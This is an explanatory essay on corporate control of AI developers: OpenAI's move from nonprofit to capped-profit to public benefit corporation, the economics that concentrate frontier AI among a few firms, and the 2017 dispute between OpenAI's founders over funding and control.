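# Who controls AI development and who benefits: OpenAI's changes of structure and the wider concentration of power

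## What it means to control an AI developer

Frontier developers are the small group of organisations that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, is one of them. The people who control such an organisation decide what it builds, who may use the result, at what price, and how much to spend on safety. They are not always the people who collect the profits. At OpenAI, a charity, a large technology company, outside investors and the staff each have some share of the control or the profits, and the division has changed more than once. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

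### Votes and profits

Control rights are the legal power to choose an organisation's directors, appoint or dismiss its managers, and approve or block major decisions. Cash-flow rights are the legal claim to a share of its profits, or of the sale price if it is sold. In a simple company, a person with a tenth of the shares has a tenth of the votes and a tenth of the profits, but founders and their lawyers can separate the two kinds of rights.

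Larkfield AI, an invented company, has 1,000 shares. The founder keeps 100 of them, which carry twenty votes each, and investors buy the other 900, which carry one vote each. Every share earns the same dividend. The founder has 2,000 of the 2,900 votes, about 69%, and gets 10% of the profits. If a rival offered $1 billion for Larkfield, $900 million would go to the investors, but the founder could turn the offer down.

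The split also changes what the founder is willing to do. Suppose the founder wants to spend $50 million on a project that will never earn anything back. The founder bears $5 million of the loss and the investors bear $45 million, so the founder has reason to go ahead if the prestige or satisfaction is worth more than $5 million to them. The founder would also bear only a tenth of the lost profit from holding back a dangerous product, a decision that outsiders might welcome.

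Larkfield could go further and issue one special share that pays no dividend but lets its holder appoint the entire board. It could also sell shares with no vote, as Snap, the company behind Snapchat, did when it went public. In *Importance of Inferior Voting Rights*, Solomon considers this far more serious for investors than the usual arrangement, in which some shares carry more votes than others.

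Shares with unequal votes used to be rare on American exchanges. From 1940 to 1986, the New York Stock Exchange barred companies that had them, according to the OECD. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) finds that about 35% of the US companies that went public in 2025 had unequal votes, compared with about 10% in 2000, and that founder-led technology firms backed by venture capitalists account for most of the recent growth. Its largest example is SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI. When SpaceX listed in June 2026, Elon Musk owned about 42% of the cash-flow rights and controlled more than 80% of the votes.

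Economists disagree about the effects of unequal voting rights. The usual worry is that founders become impossible to remove and run the company for themselves. Some theorists reply that a separate block of votes can make a change of control easier, because a buyer needs fewer shares to take over and an incumbent has less room to hold out for a high price. Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that chief executives stay longer at companies with unequal votes, and they judge the research on company value inconclusive. Most of that research concerns what shareholders gain or lose, so it offers much less evidence on whether a company's users or the public do better with equal or unequal votes.

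### Nonprofits, fiduciary duties and charitable trusts

A nonprofit may earn a surplus and pay reasonable salaries, but it may not distribute the surplus to the people who control it. It has no shareholders, so its board holds the control rights and nobody holds cash-flow rights in the ordinary sense. The California Attorney General's *Guide for Charities* explains that in California the assets of a charitable corporation are irrevocably dedicated to charity. If the directors lose interest, they may dissolve the corporation, but they must pass its assets to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes.

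Nonprofits can own very large businesses. Charitable foundations control Ikea, Rolex and the drug company Novo Nordisk, for example. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg distinguish two reasons for a nonprofit to own a business. It may want a steady income for its charitable work and let the business pursue profit much as its competitors do. Or it may want to direct how the business operates, because operating it in a particular way is itself the charitable purpose. They place OpenAI before 2025 with the second kind of nonprofit. The clothing company Patagonia combines both aims through two bodies. One nonprofit receives the profits and spends them on environmental causes, while a separate trust manages the company and keeps its production in line with environmental standards.

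Eldar and Ørberg see a particular risk in nonprofits that steer a business. Outside investors in the business want returns, and they may gain enough influence over its managers to pull it away from the nonprofit's mission. Eldar and Ørberg therefore care more about whether a nonprofit is independent of those investors than about whether it is independent of its founders and donors.

Directors of any corporation owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else or for a purpose, rather than for themselves. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiduciary Duties of a Director* describes the two that directors of California nonprofits owe, care and loyalty. Care means, roughly, that directors inform themselves and pay attention, and loyalty means that they do not use the position for their own gain.

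Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation also owe duties of care and loyalty, but they must seek the greatest long-term value for stockholders and may consider workers, customers or the public only as a means to that end (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit instead owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. OpenAI confirmed this in its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General, which set out the state's terms for not opposing the company's restructuring.

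A charitable trust is a duty to use assets given for a public purpose only for that purpose. In the narrow sense, it is an arrangement in which a trustee holds property under a will or deed, but California law defines it more broadly. Under a statute reproduced in the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charitable Trust Doctrine*, a charity that accepts a donation creates a charitable trust and must use the money for the declared purpose. If a donor gives a charitable laboratory $10 million to develop AI for the public, its directors cannot later pay the money out as a dividend. The beneficiary is the public at large, which cannot easily sue, so state attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing the duty.

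### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's business is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that has shareholders and can pay them dividends. In California, the same term refers to the standard legal form for a charity, which cannot pay profits to anyone.

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's founding certificate. The provisions do not specify how much weight each should get. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, who therefore have no claim of their own. A director who makes an informed and disinterested decision about the balance has met the duty to stockholders and the company, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved the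 decision. The company must report to its stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it to.

Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of roughly $500 billion, 2% comes to $10 billion of stock. A stock market listing would lower the threshold to $2 million.

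Delaware created the form in 2013, but its Court of Chancery, the state's main business court, did not rule on the duties of PBC directors until 29 July 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, a lender that had run short of cash. A committee of independent directors approved a rescue by two existing investors, whose holding could rise from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee should have obtained the best available price, as directors of an ordinary company must when they sell control. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the claims. He held that PBC directors must balance all three interests even in a sale, and that the statute protected this committee's decision. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that an informed PBC board that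 has no conflicts and acts for a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility".

The plaintiffs, however, were complaining about money. A stockholder who accused directors of neglecting the public benefit would raise a different question, but the same protection would probably block that claim. PBC status gives directors considerable freedom to sacrifice profit and little reason to fear a lawsuit if they don't, so it matters a great deal who appoints them.

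Suppose a board must decide whether to delay the release of a profitable AI model for six months of safety tests. Directors of an ordinary corporation may agree to the delay if they believe it protects the company's value in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may agree even if they expect stockholders to end up poorer. A nonprofit's directors must decide according to its mission, whatever the effect on profits.

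### OpenAI in 2015, 2019 and 2025

OpenAI began in December 2015 solely as a nonprofit. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders", and its backers were donors, who committed $1 billion. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary, in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, with any excess going to the nonprofit. OpenAI had no for-profit arm for more than three years before that, so accounts that date the capped-profit change to 2015 merge two separate events. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the nonprofit's chair, Taylor (2025), announced that OpenAI had completed a recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. This exchanged the capped claims for ordinary shares in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

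Since the recapitalisation, OpenAI has looked much like Larkfield with its special share. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the equity at the closing, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Yet the Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, through a separate class of stock called Class N shares, and it would keep that power even if it sold its whole equity stake (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*).

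Those who legally control an AI developer may not always be able to use that control. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the right to do. He returned within five days, after pressure from Microsoft and the employees. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) accept that the Foundation now controls the company in form, but describe OpenAI in practice as "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". Their description is a judgment about how people will behave, and the Foundation still has considerable formal powers. But the 2023 episode is a good reason to ask whether the holder of any control right could exercise it without losing the staff, money or computers the organisation depends on.

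### Concentration in a company, an industry and a society

People arguing about concentrated control of AI often confuse three situations. Within one company, control is concentrated when one person or body can choose the board and overrule everyone else, as Musk can at SpaceX. Across the industry, it is concentrated when only a few developers can build the most capable models, so that customers and governments have few alternatives. Across society, power is concentrated when so few people or organizations hold economic, political or military power that others can no longer check them.

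None of these implies the others. An industry might contain fifty competing developers, each controlled by its founder, or a single developer with a million small shareholders and no dominant one. The evidence for a company is its votes and board seats, for an industry the number of capable rivals, and for a society the strength of courts, elections and other checks. The remedies also differ. If the OpenAI Foundation gave its power to appoint directors to all the stockholders, control within OpenAI would be more widely spread, but customers would have no more developers to choose from. OpenAI's founders had the wider question in mind in 2015 when they wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". They were writing about the technology, and a company's list of shareholders shows only part of how widely that is distributed.

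### From control to benefit

Control of a developer can benefit its holders or other people in three ways. The most familiar is ownership of profits. Shareholders, including employees with stock, receive dividends or sell their shares for more than they paid, and a charity that owns shares can spend the proceeds on its cause. How much each of them gets depends on the cash-flow rights, but the people with control rights can often rewrite the cash-flow rights, as OpenAI's changes of structure show.

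Terms of access to AI matter to many more people. A hospital with no stake in a developer can gain a great deal from a cheap and reliable model, and can lose that benefit if the developer raises the price or withdraws the service. Open-weight models give the widest access, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters. OpenAI started out close to this level of openness, saying in 2015 that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. But it released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and offered GPT-3 only to paying customers in 2020, as Murray and Andhov recount. An organisation can also give a related one access instead of money. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General commits its business to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the models, research and staff time that the nonprofit reasonably needs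 for its mission.

Influence over the rules is harder to measure. Legislators and regulators decide which tests a model must pass, who pays when it causes harm and what data a developer may train on. Developers lobby, advise and bargain with them. OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it completed its recapitalisation, and it changed the plan as a result. Even a developer that loses money every year can help to write the safety standard that its competitors will have to meet.

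## Why so few organisations build the most capable models

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, covers five of the leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Musk's SpaceX. Several Chinese developers are some months behind. The main barrier to joining the leading developers is cost, much of which a developer must pay before it has sold anything.

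### Fixed costs and the advantage of size

A developer has to train a model before selling access to it. Training means running large amounts of text and other data through specialised chips to set the model's parameters. It costs the same whether the model attracts a thousand users or a billion, so it is a fixed cost. Answering requests with the finished model, called inference, is a variable cost because every answer uses chip time and electricity. Developers usually price inference by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long.

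If F is the fixed cost, Q the output and c the cost of producing each unit, then:

average cost = F/Q + c

Suppose, for illustration, that training a model costs $1 billion, running it costs $1 per million tokens, and the developer sells 1 billion units of a million tokens each. Its average cost per unit is $2, made up of $1 for training and $1 for running the model. A rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the sales spreads the same $1 billion over 100 million units, so its average cost is $11, made up of $10 for training and $1 for running the model. If both charge $3 per unit, the leader makes a profit of $1 billion and the rival loses $800 million.

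At $3, each sale contributes $2 towards the cost of training, so a developer breaks even at 500 million units. A market of 2 billion units has room for four developers of equal size. If the cost of training rises to $4 billion and demand stays the same, there is room for only one. If demand also quadruples, there is room for four again.

A single producer would always be cheapest in this example, because every additional developer has to pay for training again. Economists call this a natural monopoly. How many developers can survive depends on whether training costs grow faster than the market. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, thought it unclear which would grow faster. They also point out that one model can edit text, check computer code and plan holidays, so a large developer can spread its training costs over many industries as well as many customers.

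Running the models is expensive too. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's spending on computing power in 2025 at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. Its revenue of about $4.5 billion covered the cost of serving customers but left only $1.8 billion towards training. OpenAI used about half its computing power that year for research and training and about half for inference, a split similar to that of the leader's costs in the example. Developers also have to pay the fixed cost repeatedly. OpenAI released seven updates to GPT-4 in less than 20 months, and a developer that stopped training would soon be selling an outdated model.

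### Training costs in 2026

Published figures for the cost of training measure different things. The narrowest cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that the cost of hardware and energy for the most expensive final runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch's database and running to July 2026, shows the most expensive run still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The highest cost has therefore about doubled each year, slightly slower than the earlier trend, although the database covers only some models.

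Most of the fixed cost goes on work other than the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, basic research and generating data. Salaries are an additional cost. In the 2024 study, research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

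The broadest spending figures include the cost of serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026. A data centre that draws one gigawatt of electricity costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

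### Who has the chips

Even a developer with the money may struggle to get enough chips. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for graphics processors in data centres in early 2024. There are now serious alternatives, but some of them belong to competitors. Google designs its own AI chips, and those its partner Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 provided more computing power than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Emberson and Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. In a shortage like this, developers that signed large contracts early have an advantage over newcomers.

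The table gives Epoch's estimates of the total computing power each of the five developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. The unit is the equivalent of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
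| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | xAI, as it then was |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either may have been ahead. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at that time, and that all five together probably used less than half.

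Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it out and use some for other products. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on, so the companies they rent from include some of their main competitors.

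### Researchers, data and AI that speeds up research

Learning to build frontier models takes years, so when demand for researchers jumps, salaries rise much faster than the number of researchers. Korinek and Vipra add that good researchers want to work where the chips and other good researchers are, so a newcomer usually has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. Universities also have trouble competing. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, leaving fewer to teach the next generation.

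User data gives established developers a limited advantage. A developer can train on its users' conversations, improve its model and attract more users, but Korinek and Vipra do not think such data is the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that this kind of learning can favour firms that are behind if each additional batch of data is much less useful than the one before. Access to other data may matter more. Google can train on YouTube and Meta on Facebook and Instagram, while 79% of American news sites in one survey blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Developers can get round some of these limits by having models generate training data, but that takes more computing power.

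AI can also help its developer build the next model, which Korinek and Vipra call an "intelligence feedback loop". A developer whose internal model is better at programming than its rivals' can run more experiments, build a still better model and pull further ahead, as long as progress does not become harder too quickly. According to Epoch, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. This doesn't show how much the tools speed up research. Rivals can buy many of the same tools, so a leader gains most from whatever it has not yet released.

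### Partnerships with cloud companies

OpenAI and Anthropic got much of their early computing power through partnerships with cloud companies, which rent out data centres. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered five companies to provide information about three of these partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports its staff's findings.

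By public accounts, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The developers promised to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested. The FTC's staff call this "circular spending". It limits the investor's risk because much of the money comes back as revenue and the investor keeps its stake. One cloud company wrote that if its partner failed, it could still recover the cost of the data centres by renting them to others or using them itself.

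Besides shares and customers, the cloud companies received rights that varied by deal: to a share of revenue, to be consulted, or to see confidential financial and technical information. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Another cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive.

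The FTC's staff thought such deals might harm competition because a cloud company could restrict other developers' access to chips, make it expensive for its partner to leave, or use what it learned to compete with that partner. They did not measure any of these effects or accuse anyone of breaking the law. The deals also helped competition, since OpenAI and Anthropic probably could not have challenged Google without someone else's data centres.

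OpenAI and Anthropic look less likely to be locked in to one supplier than they did in 2024. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider, but OpenAI now also rents computing power from Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents from SpaceX as well as Amazon and Google. A start-up with less money and fewer customers would have less bargaining power.

### New entrants and customers who switch

Newcomers have reached the frontier quickly before. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead, but by November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, sixteen developers had models better than the original version. Musk's xAI, founded in March 2023, had a model that ranked it third among developers within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

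But a new company would now need far more money, and xAI's success at 2023 prices is weak evidence that another could succeed at 2026 prices. Several other start-ups had already stopped trying to build the most capable models by the end of 2024. Microsoft hired most of the staff of one of them, Inflection AI, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai.

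Customers can leave an AI developer more easily than a social network, because a ChatGPT user gains little from other people using ChatGPT. The leading models have also been close substitutes. When users compared answers in late 2024, OpenAI's top-ranked model had only about a 58% chance of beating the fourth-ranked developer's model. Businesses can choose between models from several developers on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Habit still protects the market leader, especially among ordinary users, who may see little reason to try another chatbot if theirs works.

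### Distillation and open-weight models

Developers that are behind can save money by learning from the leader's models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate another model's outputs, such as its answers to a large set of questions. The FTC found that one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

A follower also saves money if it knows which experiments succeeded. If only a tenth of the $1 billion in the earlier example pays for the final run, a rival that skipped everything else would have a fixed cost of $100 million. With a tenth of the leader's sales, its average cost would be $1 + $1 = $2, the same as the leader's. Real followers cannot skip all the experiments, and copying is a poor way to overtake the leader, but it can remove much of the leader's advantage from size.

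Companies that run open-weight models don't have to pay to train them. A cloud company can download such a model and sell access for little more than the cost of the chips and electricity. This can limit the prices of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service or its partners. The effect is weaker when open models are further behind closed ones.

On Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. In cyber capabilities, the lag was 6–7 months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, or train on the questions by accident,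 so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

Assessments of particular models show the same disagreement. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, further than its Chinese maker's own results suggested. A few months later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had passed Claude Opus 4.8 on a popular text ranking and cost 40% less. That headline goes too far, because Opus 4.8 had stopped being Anthropic's flagship the month before and Anthropic had already released a stronger model. But customers who didn't need the latest model had a cheaper option.

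Someone still has to pay for training open-weight models. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 was probably the best of them when it came out, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, although investors valued it at $65 billion by July 2026, according to CAISI. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it makes its money from advertising. If investors or parent companies stopped funding them, the supply of free models could shrink, and the gap would probably widen.

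### A monopoly, a stable group or a contested field?

Recent revenue figures suggest that OpenAI is not extending its lead, as it would if it were becoming a monopolist. At the end of 2023, its models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, with 39% through OpenAI itself and 30% through Microsoft's products. Google had 7%. For 2026 the closest comparison is annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. Epoch AI projected from earlier growth rates that Anthropic might overtake OpenAI around the middle of 2026. These revenue figures are not market shares, and they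 leave out Google and Meta.

The members of the leading group have changed much less than their order. Korinek and Vipra's top four developers in November 2024 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, with Meta also in the top ten. Epoch's five in September 2026 are the same organisations, although xAI now belongs to SpaceX. The field is probably best described as a small group of developers that compete hard, followed closely by Chinese developers with much less revenue.

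For customers, a group of five developers is very different from a monopoly. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a standard model in which equal-sized firms choose how much to produce, and market power equals 1 divided by the number of firms. Market power falls from 1 with a single firm to 0.2 with five, but only to 0.1 with ten. Real developers differ greatly in size, but the model gives a reason to worry more about losing the third or fourth serious competitor than about failing to gain a twentieth.

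High concentration does not prove that firms can overcharge. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that efficient firms may simply have won more customers. In 2024, many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. In the earlier example, that would mean a price of $1, which would leave each developer with nothing to pay for training.

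Such losses could also end the present competition. Korinek and Vipra compare it with the early years of digital platforms, when many companies lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors could raise their profits. One developer might also get far ahead of the others if AI greatly accelerated that developer's research. Chips could be another obstacle to newcomers. Epoch thinks the top developers may use a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years, and a new competitor would then have to outbid them for it.

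## OpenAI's early funders and the 2017 dispute over control

OpenAI's founders wanted to stop Google from controlling advanced AI alone. Within two years they had fallen out over whether one of them should control OpenAI. Many of their messages became public through Elon Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to him. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, puts them in order. Both sides had reason to publish the messages that helped them, so the record probably has gaps.

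### An alternative to Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), wrote to Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman proposed a rival whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world".

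Altman's first plan for governing the new laboratory, in June 2015, was meant to keep AI out of one company's hands. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five wealthy men would govern the laboratory and decide what was good for the world whenever that was unclear: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

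By November the plan was for a board of Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher they were recruiting from Google, plus two outsiders whom the three would elect. The board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk thought an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably work better.

Musk's draft of the founding announcement said that the power of AI should not be "overly concentrated". Altman's revision said it should not be concentrated "in the hands of the few". The published version dropped both phrases and kept only the hope that AI would be widely distributed. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as the technology advanced, because everyone could share the benefits of AI without seeing the science. Musk answered "Yup", according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024).

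### The $1 billion pledge

Altman and Greg Brockman, formerly technology chief of the payments company Stripe, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told Brockman that this would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should announce $1 billion. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide," he wrote. The announcement named nine backers: Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research. OpenAI said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

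OpenAI received about 13% of the $1 billion its funders had pledged. In a court motion, OpenAI (2025) put the donations it received from 2016 to 2020 at $133.2 million, based on its tax filings. Donations in 2021 added only $3,066, according to TechStory. At the trial in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer pressed Musk on whether he had backed away from his own financial commitment, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports.

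Published figures for the amount Musk gave OpenAI range from $15 million to $100 million. The best supported is about $38 million, listed as undisputed in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Of this, $12.7 million went toward rent on OpenAI's offices until September 2020. That leaves about $25 million, or roughly five of the $5 million quarterly payments he made in 2016 and 2017.

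OpenAI had earlier said that Musk gave "less than $45M" in total. That upper limit is consistent with $38 million, but some news reports, including one by Fortune (2025), gave the amount as "around $45 million". Musk claimed in March 2023 to have given $100 million and then, in a television interview, about $50 million. The Tribune reported that journalists at TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million to him in official filings. This is probably because Musk did not pay OpenAI directly. His early gifts went through YC.org, which collected donations for OpenAI until it had its own charitable status, and later ones went through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gets the tax deduction immediately and recommends which charities should receive the money, but the fund owns it.

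### Musk, Hoffman and the other pledgers

Musk's $38 million was about 29% of all donations to OpenAI up to 2020, but he was much more important at the beginning. According to Brockman's notes of a November 2017 meeting, Musk complained that he had supplied 70% of the cash and that some people named on the website had given nothing. He was co-chair and a director, and staff consulted him about salaries and contracts. In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that the offer made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement.

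Musk wanted a serious rival to DeepMind, but he also used OpenAI to help Tesla. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he asked OpenAI in early 2017 to send people to fix Tesla's self-driving software. Sutskever, Brockman and two colleagues spent considerable time on the problem, and Tesla then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy.

Hoffman's money mattered most when Musk withheld funding during the negotiations of late 2017 and Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI (2018) announced that Hoffman was "significantly increasing" his contribution. OpenAI's accounts don't give the amount or his reasons. Hoffman was not on the board then, though he later joined it and invested in the for-profit company. By replacing Musk's money, he took away much of Musk's bargaining power, whether or not he meant to.

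Among the other pledgers, YC Research never donated, according to the filings that TechStory describes. Altman lent OpenAI $3.75 million and later forgave the debt, although the Associated Press's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption listed a $10 million loan from him. In 2018 OpenAI announced several new donors, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve. After Musk left, the board consisted of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Holden Karnofsky, whose seat had come with a grant.

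### Open Philanthropy's board seat

Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. Karnofsky joined the board and, with one other director, was to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. If Open Philanthropy paid the whole grant by 2020, donors other than Musk and Open Philanthropy gave about $65 million.

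OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably be one of the most important organisations involved, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for AI safety research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. He did not share all of the founders' original views. Open Philanthropy thought distributing AI widely might reduce the risks, but might also increase them if some breakthroughs had to be kept secure.

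The grant page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Critics soon questioned what the money had bought. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if OpenAI did not much need the money, its gain was Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a safety project. Other critics have said the grant helped speed up AI development. Its defenders reply that OpenAI had other willing funders and would have raised money from investors sooner without the grant.

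There is little public evidence of what Karnofsky achieved on the board. In September 2017 Altman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had not firmly committed to anything. He was still a director when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary 18 months later.

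### The negotiations of 2017

The argument about OpenAI's structure began with the cost of computing. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that researchers could now run a single experiment on hundreds of chips, so a competitive laboratory needed 10 to 100 times as many as before. In July he wrote that OpenAI had to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. All the donations OpenAI received up to 2020 would have covered little more than 1% of $10 billion.

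Musk and the others agreed at first. After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman reported that Musk, like Sutskever and himself, thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. A week later Brockman proposed starting a for-profit in 2018 that would also make hardware, followed at an unknown date by a government project. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat top professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" and said it was time for the next step.

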